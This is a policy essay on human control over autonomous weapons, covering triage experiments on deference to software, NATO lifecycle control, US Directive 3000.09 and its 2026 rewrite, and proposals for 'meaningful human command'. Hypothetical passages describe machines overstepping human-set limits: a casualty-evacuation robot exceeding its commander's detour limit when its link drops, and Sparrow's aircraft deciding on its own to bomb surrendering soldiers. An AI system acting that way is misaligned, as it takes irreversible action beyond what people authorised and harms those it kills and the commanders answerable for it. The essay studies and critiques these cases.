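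The advice arrangement also produced the most worrying result. Many participants took the software's disagreement as a reason to change their decision. They assumed its advice reflected what doctors generally do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". The researchers had based the advice on the choices of ten non-experts. While deferring to it, the participants felt in control and thought that their decisions followed their own values.

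The work went faster when participants shared decisions with the software, but most found it hard to keep track of all the patients. They felt they had to watch the software's patients too, because it might use up the beds they needed for their own. Soldiers would have a similar problem if a robot handled the "easy" targets on one side of a position. The robot's fire could give the unit away or drive the enemy towards another squad, and so change the decisions left to the soldiers.

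The software could explain its decisions in all three arrangements. Participants rarely used the explanations, although they called them useful afterwards. One said of the autonomous arrangement, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." The soldiers in the American surveys also asked for explanations, but they might well ignore them in a fight. An army could make better use of explanations in training, when soldiers have time to learn what kinds of mistakes the robot makes.

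None of the participants felt that stating their values beforehand had given them control, even when they thought the software had followed those values. This is a problem for the plan to reduce soldiers' workload through prior control, because soldiers may accept the arrangement to save effort and then stop feeling responsible for what the robot does. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that people who do not feel responsible will lack the motivation to supervise.

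### Control across a weapon's life

NATO researchers have tried to describe control so that it covers both the operator and the people who work on a weapon long before anyone fires it. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a 2024 NATO symposium paper by the British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish, draws on four years of work by one of the alliance's research groups. The group describes control as the ability to make informed choices in time to influence a system, to bring about a wanted effect or prevent an unwanted one.

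An earlier NATO team divided this ability into six dimensions. The person must be free to choose among courses of action, be able to change the system's behaviour and have time to do so. The person must also understand the situation, understand the system and be able to predict what it will do. All six are matters of degree. For example, a soldier with an emergency stop can change a robot's behaviour only by stopping the robot. If the robot is covering a retreat, people may die if it stops, so the soldier has little freedom of choice.

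Boardman and McNeish accept that real-time supervision is sometimes impossible or undesirable. People then have to exercise more of the control earlier, and the paper lists where they can do this, from national rules and the first technical requirements to training data, testing, rules of engagement, soldiers' training and the reporting of mistakes. If an army connects the weapon to other systems, it has to assess the combination again, because two machines that behave well separately may not behave well together.

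For example, if a robot confuses spades with rifles at dusk, the people who write its requirements could ask for tests with farm tools in poor light. Testers could measure how often the software makes the mistake, and instructors could show soldiers examples. The company commander could then forbid automatic firing near farmland after sunset. If the robot still marked a farmer as a target, the operator could stop it and report the error to the engineers.

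Every link in this chain has to work, and the link between testing and training failed with the Patriot. Spreading control over many people also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, as van Diggelen and colleagues note of their own patterns. An army could claim that a weapon was under human control throughout its life even though nobody in the platoon could have stopped it. Boardman and McNeish discuss this danger as "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has little or no real influence.

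NATO has not settled what control requires either. A report by one of its research groups appeared on 14 January 2026, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). Nordic Defence Sector, a defence news site, reports that the group found broad agreement that control is necessary, but not on what it means in practice. The group treats control as part of a complex system of people and technology, so an army cannot test control by examining the robot alone.

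### What a trial could measure

NATO STO, the alliance's science and technology organisation, called for robust ways to measure meaningful human control in its summary of the 2024 symposium. Van der Waa and colleagues had found few, if any, practical measures in 2021. They proposed asking people whether they felt in control and checking whether the team's behaviour followed the relevant rules and its members' values. A team could score well on all of these because nothing difficult happened, so a trial for an armed robot would need harder tests.

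Testers could measure how long an operator needs to understand a situation by pausing an exercise and asking who the robot is aiming at, who else is nearby and what the robot will do next. They could then compare the time needed for correct answers with the time available before the robot fires. If operators need 12 seconds but have only 10, the design has failed. This test does not show whether operators will act on what they understand.

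Successful interventions, meaning planted errors that the operator stops, are closer to what matters. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a thesis based on another triage experiment, used a related design in which participants worked with either a biased or an unbiased adviser. Armies need many planted errors to learn much. If an operator stops 18 out of 20, the observed success rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. Counting interventions also misses errors that a commander prevented by keeping the robot out of a village.

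To assess prior control, testers can compare what the platoon leader expects the robot to do with what it does. Before a mission, the leader would write down how the robot will act if a friendly patrol returns early, a civilian picks up a rifle or the radio link fails. The testers would then stage these events. A leader who gets most of the predictions wrong should not send the robot out. However, the test covers only situations that somebody thought of. A good score also does not make the weapon acceptable, since a leader may correctly predict that the robot will shoot a surrendering soldier.

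Felt responsibility is easy to measure with a questionnaire, but the results are easy to misread. The triage participants felt most responsible when they were following amateur advice, and an operator may feel responsible for a shot that nobody could have prevented. The measure is more useful as a warning, because soldiers who say the robot's shots are not their responsibility are probably not watching it closely.

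Workload also needs careful interpretation, because a low workload can mean that the controls are good or that the operator has stopped checking. Mezzacappa's laboratory has compared three ways of arranging a robot's crew, using a standard workload questionnaire and the crew's performance. It plans to study override controls and the displays that operators need when the signal is delayed.

These measures all focus on individuals, but several people may share control of one robot. *Team Metrics* (2024), a Dutch study of teams that control several drones, calls for measures of teamwork, coordination and readiness across the people and machines involved. For a robot like those in Ukraine, testers could time how long news of a soldier's surrender takes to get from the drone crew to the gunner. If it takes 20 seconds and the gun fires after 10, the news will arrive too late for even an alert gunner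 to act on it.

A single exercise could provide most of these measurements. The most demanding version would put the robot behind its own infantry at dusk, with many friendly soldiers and few enemies in view, and cut the radio link halfway through.

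## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on weapons that do some or all of their own targeting, sets rules for how to test an armed robot and who has to approve it. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. A revised version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another update, due by early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so the 2023 text probably still applies.

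The 2023 revision changed the wording more than the policy. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart, ethical principles and a new working group, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The directive resembles Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 account of meaningful human control. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version (Scharre, 2023), and Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that his Pentagon office rewrote it. Horowitz, now the directive's most detailed public defender, is therefore partly defending his own work.

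### What "appropriate levels" asks for

The directive's central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule leaves open when they exercise it, so a commander can do so when sending a robot on a mission, and an operator can do so when switching it on. Neither has to approve each attack. Horowitz points out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and says the omission was deliberate.

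Officials often misstate what the directive requires. Senior defence leaders sometimes speak of a human-in-the-loop requirement, and Horowitz recalls an Air Force official promising "meaningful human control". The US government has consistently opposed that phrase, arguing that it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes human judgement as involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

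The directive classifies a weapon by who chooses its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular tank formation. Its software may still find possible targets and time the shot. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, even if an operator can override it.

The robot on the platoon's flank is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though the soldier can stop it with a button. The directive does not prohibit it, and would not prohibit a version without the button if the robot passed its tests and reviews and the platoon leader made an informed decision to switch it on.

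### Testing, limits and controls

The services have to test these weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and look for behaviour nobody anticipated. After changes to the software, they must check that its safety features still work. They must also certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement, and make sure that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy cannot do. The Army failed to do this with the Patriot when it left known misclassifications out of the crews' training.

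A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from the operator. A robot that has lost its radio link cannot receive instructions, so it would have to break off if it could not stay within those limits. Losing the link does not by itself breach them. If a platoon leader has set a robot to cover a strip of ground for an hour, and jamming starts after ten minutes, the robot may be able to go on firing for the remaining 50 minutes and still comply with this rule.

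The directive sets no maximum time or area. A careless commander could intend the robot to cover the edge of a village all night, and the robot could shoot farmers without exceeding those limits. But another paragraph requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The controls must show trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform by itself. They must also report the system's status and give clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case needed this information, because the order to bring the launchers to ready also let the software fire.

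The directive allows for some unintended attacks, so it does not promise the "no chance" of friendly fire that soldiers asked the Army for. Services have to "minimize" failures, which the directive defines as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. This does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figure.

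### Senior review, and a platoon on foot

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials check whether tests and training have shown that people can use the weapon with appropriate judgement, and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended.

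If a service substantially changes an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or intended surroundings, it may need both approvals again. A robot approved for open ground could need a new review before an army used it in villages. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver clause does not cover the separate testing rules.

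The directive does not require senior review for experiments. Horowitz stresses that it does not limit research, prototyping or experimentation, and its definition of fielding excludes tests and exercises. An experimental platoon could therefore train beside an autonomous robot before any of the three officials had reviewed it.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
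- supervised autonomous weapons that defend occupied installations, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, by engaging materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) in attacks that come very fast or in large numbers;
- supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed remote-controlled or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

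A robot protecting a platoon on foot falls outside the exemption for occupied bases and vehicles. If it fires at people, it does not qualify because the exemption covers only materiel targets. If it only shoots down incoming drones, the targets are materiel and the attack is fast enough, but soldiers lying in a field are not in a vehicle. Their position for the night is hardly an installation either, although the directive does not define the word, and a fortified outpost might count.

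| What the robot does | What it defends | Is senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only at targets that a soldier has selected | Anything | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Selects and shoots people | Anything | Yes |
| Shoots down drones under supervision | An occupied base | No |
| Shoots down drones under supervision | An armoured vehicle with its crew inside | No |
| Shoots down drones under supervision | Itself or another uncrewed vehicle | No |
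| Shoots down drones under supervision | A platoon on foot in the open | Yes, on the plain wording |

The Army can therefore field an automatic gun more easily to protect a robot than to protect infantry. The directive gives no reason for the difference, but a sensible one is that soldiers on foot may walk into the line of fire. Commanders have to make sure that nobody uses an exempt weapon for other purposes without specific approval. Otherwise, a unit might be tempted to describe the gun as the robot's self-defence and use it to protect the platoon as well.

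Horowitz says defences for bases and ships can skip the extra review because they have existed for decades and the ordinary procedures are good enough. The Patriot missile system gives reason to doubt this. Its automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption today, since a crewed aircraft also counts as materiel, yet the Army's ordinary procedures did not prevent the deaths of three allied and American airmen in 2003.

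The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons may matter more for ground robots. If the software finds a figure, marks it as hostile and waits for a soldier to press "fire", the soldier has selected the target under the directive. The robot then needs no senior review, even if soldiers rarely refuse its proposals. The testing rules still apply, and a good test would count refusals, but the directive does not specifically require this.

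### Judgement before the fight

Horowitz defends the directive by comparing future weapons with ones that armed forces already use. When a ship's Phalanx gun works automatically, a commander has authorised the ship's defence and an operator has switched the gun to automatic mode. Horowitz then imagines a missile that uses AI to recognise its target and is fired where radio does not work. A commander has authorised force, an operator launches the missile, and nobody can call it back. The same is true of some radar-guided missiles today. He reasons that if human judgement before launch is enough for the radar-guided missiles, it is enough for one with a better seeker.

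Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends this argument to a weapon's whole life, as the NATO researchers did with control. Human judgement includes developers' choices of training data and screen design, as well as a commander's limits on targets, area and duration. Operators can still guide, watch and stop the weapon, but in some ways they have the least control, and the limits a commander sets beforehand can accomplish more than an operator's last-minute intervention.

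The experiments on automation bias support this low view of the operator, but they do not show that earlier judgement can replace the operator's. Whether it can depends on how much can change between the decision and the shot. The situation will probably still be much as the operator expected after a missile has searched open sea for two minutes, but it may not be after a robot has been left on a flank for eight hours. The platoon leader could renew the permission every hour, which would help if a patrol returned early but not if an enemy surrendered during the countdown.

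Testing reduces the problem by showing commanders what the robot tends to do in such cases. But Just Security concedes that no testing can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. Horowitz thinks it is easier to show that autonomous weapons work against ships and aircraft than against individual people, whose combatant status the software would have to determine. He calls an autonomous tank probably one of the hardest weapons to build and test, and expects it to have narrow missions and extensive human oversight. By his account, the case for judgement in advance is therefore weakest for robots that fight among infantry.

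The US Air Force plans to fly uncrewed fighters, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft, alongside piloted ones. As Horowitz described the plan in 2025, the first generation would fly largely by themselves while a human pilot flying with them oversaw the use of force, including weapons release. He also imagines a second generation in which a commander authorises a mission against enemy bombers, and the aircraft identify the bombers and launch missiles without further human approval. The commander would remain responsible. Under the directive, that change would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one used for attack, so it would need senior review.

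### Elastic words and unseen reviews

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Much of the text does depend on words that can be interpreted loosely. Judgement has to be "appropriate", confidence "sufficient" and risk "acceptable", and a modified weapon needs a new review if it differs "substantially" from the original.

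The defence of this wording, like that of "meaningful human control", is that no single level suits every weapon and setting. That is fair, and the law uses flexible terms for the same reason, such as when it requires drivers to take "reasonable" care. But courts publish their decisions, so over the years people learn what "reasonable" means in a skid on ice or outside a school. The Pentagon has not published decisions showing what it considered appropriate for any particular robot.

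The public record does not make clear whether the senior review has been used much. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report to Congress that found no weapon known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a defence official would not comment on individual systems. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still disclosing little about how it applies the directive.

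Human Rights Watch also asked who decides whether a weapon needs review. The directive requires the services to submit any weapon that needs it, and the working group advises them if they ask. The acquisition rules are supposed to make the services document any claim to an exemption. A service that wrongly thinks its robot is exempt could therefore document that claim without the three senior officials reviewing the robot.

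Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive within 30 days, report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service. These duties partly address the complaint about secrecy, but they don't require the reviewers' findings to be shared with the public or with soldiers who fight beside the robots.

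Horowitz says that some people in the Pentagon wrongly believed autonomous weapons were forbidden, and that fear of the review slows development. He considers the review a simple checklist of existing rules, and thinks that passing it could make soldiers more willing to use a weapon. Soldiers would have more reason to trust the weapon if they could read the results of the review.

### The dispute over the 2026 rewrite

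Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had begun to loosen the Pentagon's AI policies before Trump ordered the new update. On 9 January 2026 he told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports.

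Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's rejection of those limits as a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. But the directive had never banned fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could refuse a supplier's ban and still comply with the directive. The dispute is weaker evidence about whether the Pentagon will follow its own rules on testing and review.

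Trump's memorandum of 5 June, known as NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It also called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps combat veteran, asked Hegseth in a letter how the new version would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting allied troops or local people so that the host country would expel American forces. Testing for accidents might not reveal that danger, because the enemy would look for errors the testers had missed.

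Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that another senator, Mark Kelly, added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill that would write the 2023 directive into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the provision's purpose as keeping humans in authority over lethal force. A law would make it harder for the Pentagon to weaken the rules by itself. But if the law kept the directive's present wording, including the phrase "appropriate levels", it would still not require anyone to approve a particular shot.

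People also disagree about what the directive should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should extend to software that selects targets and assigns drones or robots to strike them. Suppose a ground robot fires only at coordinates it receives, and a separate program picks the coordinates. Reviewers who looked only at the robot might see a weapon that follows instructions. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it might not cover the program. Yet the robot and the program together can select and engage a target without a human choosing it.

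CSIS is right that this is a gap, and its definition would close it. CSIS also wants the United States to experiment with autonomy faster, so it is not asking for more reviews out of general caution. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, agrees that the terms cause confusion but favours a more modest update. Even the Congressional Research Service's primer contrasts autonomous weapons with human-supervised ones, although the directive classes both as autonomous.

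### A command for autonomous warfare

While the rewrite was pending, the Pentagon started to reorganise the forces that would use these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Each service would also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

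Citing a memo of 30 November, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October. A new command of this type needs authority from Congress. If Congress does not act, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

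The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly. The memo also requires the services to create robotics career fields, which could give units more of the specialists that Ukrainian robot commanders have asked for. Vincent's account of the memo does not mention the directive or human judgement over force.

Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities". The directive makes the services and the head of Special Operations Command responsible for testing weapons, training operators and submitting weapons for senior review. If the new command buys and fields its own robots, it will need the same duties, and the overdue revision of the directive would be the obvious place to assign them.

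## The proposal to replace control with command

Under the American directive, a commander can exercise judgement when sending out a robot and need not watch what it does afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues, who work at two Australian universities and RAND Australia, want armies to organise all their work with robots in roughly this way, replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". The commander would give the robot a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the robot would work out the rest, as a human subordinate does under mission command.

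### The case for command

The argument starts from a conflict between control and autonomy. An army buys an autonomous robot so that nobody has to steer it, but must then assign someone to watch it closely enough to intervene. Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to build such a machine and then restrict it to actions a supervisor can follow.

Close supervision is also harder in war than in a factory, because an enemy is trying to disrupt it. The enemy can defeat a robot that needs a continuous link by cutting the link, but a robot that was given its purpose and limits beforehand can carry on without it. Another reason to supervise less is that supervision takes time, as the SESU researchers complained after their simulation.

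Armies have long had to solve this problem for people. Battalion commanders can't watch every rifleman, so they train them, give orders, set limits and answer for the result. Australian doctrine includes responsibility and accountability in command, and uses "control" more narrowly, for seeing that others carry out their orders. Hepworth and colleagues would base accountability for robots on this structure instead of on one operator's power to override a machine. Their proposal is attractive because people in the experiments gave way to a machine's wrong advice.

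The philosopher Nathan Wood reaches a compatible conclusion, that armies can permissibly use weapons that select and engage targets with no human oversight at the time.

The proposal differs less from earlier views of human control than its name suggests. Hepworth and colleagues define control as direct oversight with the capacity to intervene, but Horowitz and Scharre never required a way to abort an attack, and Dutch researchers at TNO count instructions given beforehand as a form of control. Under several existing accounts, a commander who sets limits, receives reports and changes the orders when necessary has meaningful human control.

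The new phrase also keeps the word "meaningful", which an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the "Achilles' Heel" of the debate on autonomous weapons. It is no easier to say when command is meaningful than when control is.

### Which principles of mission command a machine can meet

Bunker (2020), in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, assessed whether armed robots could meet the principles of mission command. According to AUSA, the US Army's professional association, which published the paper, he wrote that machines do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". Hepworth and colleagues reassessed six of the principles and changed his verdict on four:

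| Principle | What it means | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Commander and subordinate have confidence in each other | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Both see the problem, the purpose and the risks in the same way | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | The subordinate acts towards the purpose when the orders run out | Yes and no | Yes |
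| Mission orders | Orders state what to achieve, not how | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | The subordinate acts independently within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | The subordinate weighs risks and acts decisively | Yes | Yes |

Mutual trust gets a "No" because a commander can become confident that a robot will perform, but the robot cannot trust the commander. Hepworth and colleagues think the commander's confidence can be enough if the robot is reliable and humans keep overseeing it.

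For some jobs, command can probably work without mutual trust, because a robot does not need to believe that its superior will stand by it after an honest mistake. But the commander loses the objections a sergeant could raise to an order that seems wrong, including objections about problems nobody foresaw. A robot reports only the problems its software can recognise.

The four upgraded ratings rest on weak evidence. Hepworth and colleagues base them on their own fictional example, in which a robot interprets a commander's intent correctly. The example illustrates how the idea would work, but it can't show that any machine can do this. They acknowledge elsewhere in the chapter that researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, and that a machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

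### A robot evacuates a casualty

In the example, a loitering munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of immediate surgery. Anti-aircraft threats rule out a helicopter. The commander decides to send the soldier to a field hospital on an uncrewed ground vehicle and gives the vehicle a spoken order.

The robot offers three routes. One is fast but crosses open ground, one runs under trees along a track that debris may block, and one is well hidden but steep and slow. The commander picks the track under the trees and tells the robot to put concealment before speed. The robot must report if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The robot repeats back the main points of the order.

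On the way, the robot raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2% to 3% to the journey, so it makes the change by itself and sends a short message. Then it reaches a fallen tree. The detour would add 7%, which is over the limit, so the robot sends the commander an update. The message does not get through at first because the robot is in a communications dead zone, and it takes the detour anyway. When the robot is partway round, the commander receives the notification and replies, "Detour approved".

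Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, and a human driver who did the same would deserve praise. On a 40-minute journey, the 5% limit would allow two extra minutes. The detour would exceed that by only 48 seconds, whereas waiting by the tree for the radio to recover could have killed the soldier.

But the order did not cover a lost link, and the robot relaxed its limits because of it. The example does not indicate how far it could have relaxed them. It might have taken a 30% detour on the same reasoning, or crossed the open ground that the commander had rejected. If a robot gets more freedom whenever it loses contact, an enemy could also free it from some of its commander's limits by jamming the radio.

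### The same robot with a machine gun

Suppose the commander now sends the robot to guard a track until dawn. It may fire at armed people inside a marked strip and must request permission before firing at anyone outside it.

| Step in the evacuation | The same step with a gun | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| The commander states the purpose and limits | Guard the track; fire only inside the strip | Yes, for limits that the software can measure |
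| The robot proposes routes | It proposes positions and shows what it could hit from each | Yes |
| It repeats the order back | It displays the strip, the target types and what it will do if the link fails | Partly; this confirms the settings but not how it will treat a surprise |
| It makes a small change and reports it | It moves a few metres for a better view | Yes, if the move does not put friends or civilians in the line of fire |
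| It asks before exceeding a limit | It asks before firing at a figure outside the strip | Only if the link works and someone has time to answer |
| It loses the link and exceeds the limit | It fires at the figure without an answer | No |
| The commander approves afterwards | The commander learns that it has fired | No |

The commander's approval mattered in the evacuation because the detour was still under way, and the robot could have turned back if the commander had disagreed. Once a bullet has hit someone, the commander can say whether they would have approved the shot but can't reverse it.

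Waiting also has different consequences. The casualty might have died while the robot waited for an answer, but a guard robot that holds its fire may lose only the track, unless soldiers are sleeping behind it.

The limits are also harder to state. Software can measure a 5% delay, but there is no such figure for how certain it must be that a man is not surrendering, or for how much harm to civilians is excessive.

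Hepworth and colleagues admire initiative in an ambulance, but an armed robot that showed the same initiative would break the Pentagon directive's rule about staying within the commander's intended time and area. An army could let a robot move more freely when it loses its link, but never fire more freely. That would stop it from shooting at the figure outside the strip, though it could still shoot someone inside the strip who had just raised both hands.

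No officer approves a corporal's shots in time either, and this is the best argument for treating robots as subordinates. But officers can delegate the decision to a corporal partly because a corporal can stand trial and may hold fire even when the orders and the law allow a shot. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do.

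### Devitt's directives written in advance

Hepworth and colleagues credit the phrase "meaningful human command" to Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist whose earlier chapter has the same main title as their paper. Their proposal relies on a robot's grasp of intent, while Devitt's relies on a document called an "advance control directive". In it, a commander would decide beforehand what a machine may do while it is out of contact, or acting too fast or too slowly for people to follow. The document is similar to an advance care directive in medicine, which records which treatments patients want if they become unable to decide.

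The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulation, they would slow down a fast exchange, such as defence against an incoming missile, so that people could examine each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol so that nobody had to sit through uneventful weeks. The finished directive would describe the machine and the conditions it can work in, list its authorised missions and actions, and set out the legal obligations and the commander's goals and risk preferences. It would also name who is responsible for each function and specify the records the machine must keep.

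Devitt's machine could take only the actions in its directive, so it would have stopped at the fallen tree unless someone had planned for one. This restriction is a disadvantage in an ambulance, but it is preferable in an armed robot.

It also makes the directive depend heavily on foresight. Devitt argues that commanders and machines should be agile, citing the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. A directive that spells out many possible situations and responses is more like that plan than like mission orders.

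Devitt acknowledges a great deal of evidence that care directives, the medical precedent, often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, although they have helped some patients, including people with dementia. Patients' conditions change quickly, and discussing every possibility in enough depth beforehand is extremely hard. Devitt tells militaries to take this evidence seriously, but hopes that a machine's functions can be narrow enough to plan for. The chapter's less controversial examples, such as robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and a torpedo sent to disable a ship, would be much easier to plan for than a firefight in a village.

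The comparison also fails because a patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander authorizes the deaths of other people. Devitt grants that the risks differ, but points out that commanders may suffer moral injury, the psychological harm of being responsible for something they believe was wrong. Another difference is that a doctor or relative reads the care directive at the bedside and may notice that it does not fit the case, but nobody makes that check for a robot that has lost its communications link.

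If a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, the directive should explain why and allow others to scrutinise the reasoning. Devitt does not claim that signing it makes the attack acceptable. The commander who signs is morally responsible only if they were free to decide, had the relevant facts and could foresee the consequences. An officer whose staff left the robot's known errors out of the briefing would not meet these conditions. The Patriot crews' training had the same kind of gap.

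### Who answers for a wrongful killing

The best-known argument that nobody may be responsible comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the article on minotaur teams. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned, and perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow considers who should face one when the aircraft does it.

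The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. If the weapon learns from experience, it may also make choices they could neither predict nor control. Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they would if artillery shells landed off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, but thinks it becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer takes the blame for its choices. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

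Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but cannot bear full responsibility themselves. This leaves a "responsibility gap". He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who gets the blame. He argues that someone must be answerable for each death because we owe even our enemies that much respect, and because their families are entitled to know who decided and why.

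This argument mostly doesn't apply to today's ground robots. An officer who sends out a robot knowing that it confuses spades with rifles is much like one who fires inaccurate shells near a village. But Hepworth and colleagues want robots autonomous enough to interpret a commander's intent and plan for themselves, which would bring them closer to the case Sparrow describes.

They reply that a weapon is always deployed through a chain of human decisions, so a chain of responsibility always exists. People do design the robot, test it, buy it, brief it and send it out, but someone can be part of that chain without being guilty of anything. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites a description of how this already happens in air strikes. The person who estimates civilian casualties feels that the commander demanded an unrealistic figure,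 the commander believes the information was good, and everyone can blame the intelligence. Software adds more people to the chain, such as those who label its training data. Bo reports that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI-enabled targeting system.

Bo was answering the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who points out that wars between humans have the same gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime. Heller therefore thinks the gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger, and he expects them to make fewer such mistakes. Bo argues that the existing gap is no reason to accept another, and that nobody can cleanly compare human and machine errors when people and software produce them together.

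Heller is right that some deaths in war have no culprit. But a court can question a soldier to find out whether a mistake was honest. With a robot, the court would have to ask whether the people who tested and fielded it had taken enough care, and a war crimes charge usually requires more than carelessness.

### Why calling the robot a subordinate does not help

International criminal law has a doctrine for commanders who fail to control their forces, called command or superior responsibility. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) lists its three elements under the statute of the International Criminal Court. There must be a superior and a subordinate, the superior must have known of the crimes (or, for a military commander, should have known), and the superior must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. If robots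 are subordinates, the doctrine might seem to fill Sparrow's gap.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that command responsibility can apply to autonomous weapons. A commander can withdraw such a weapon, replace it, or limit its area, targets and time, which resembles a commander's power over soldiers. They also think the weapon need only carry out the outward act of a crime, such as an attack on civilians. In support, they point to soldiers who escape punishment because of an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, while their superior can still be liable for failing to prevent the crime.

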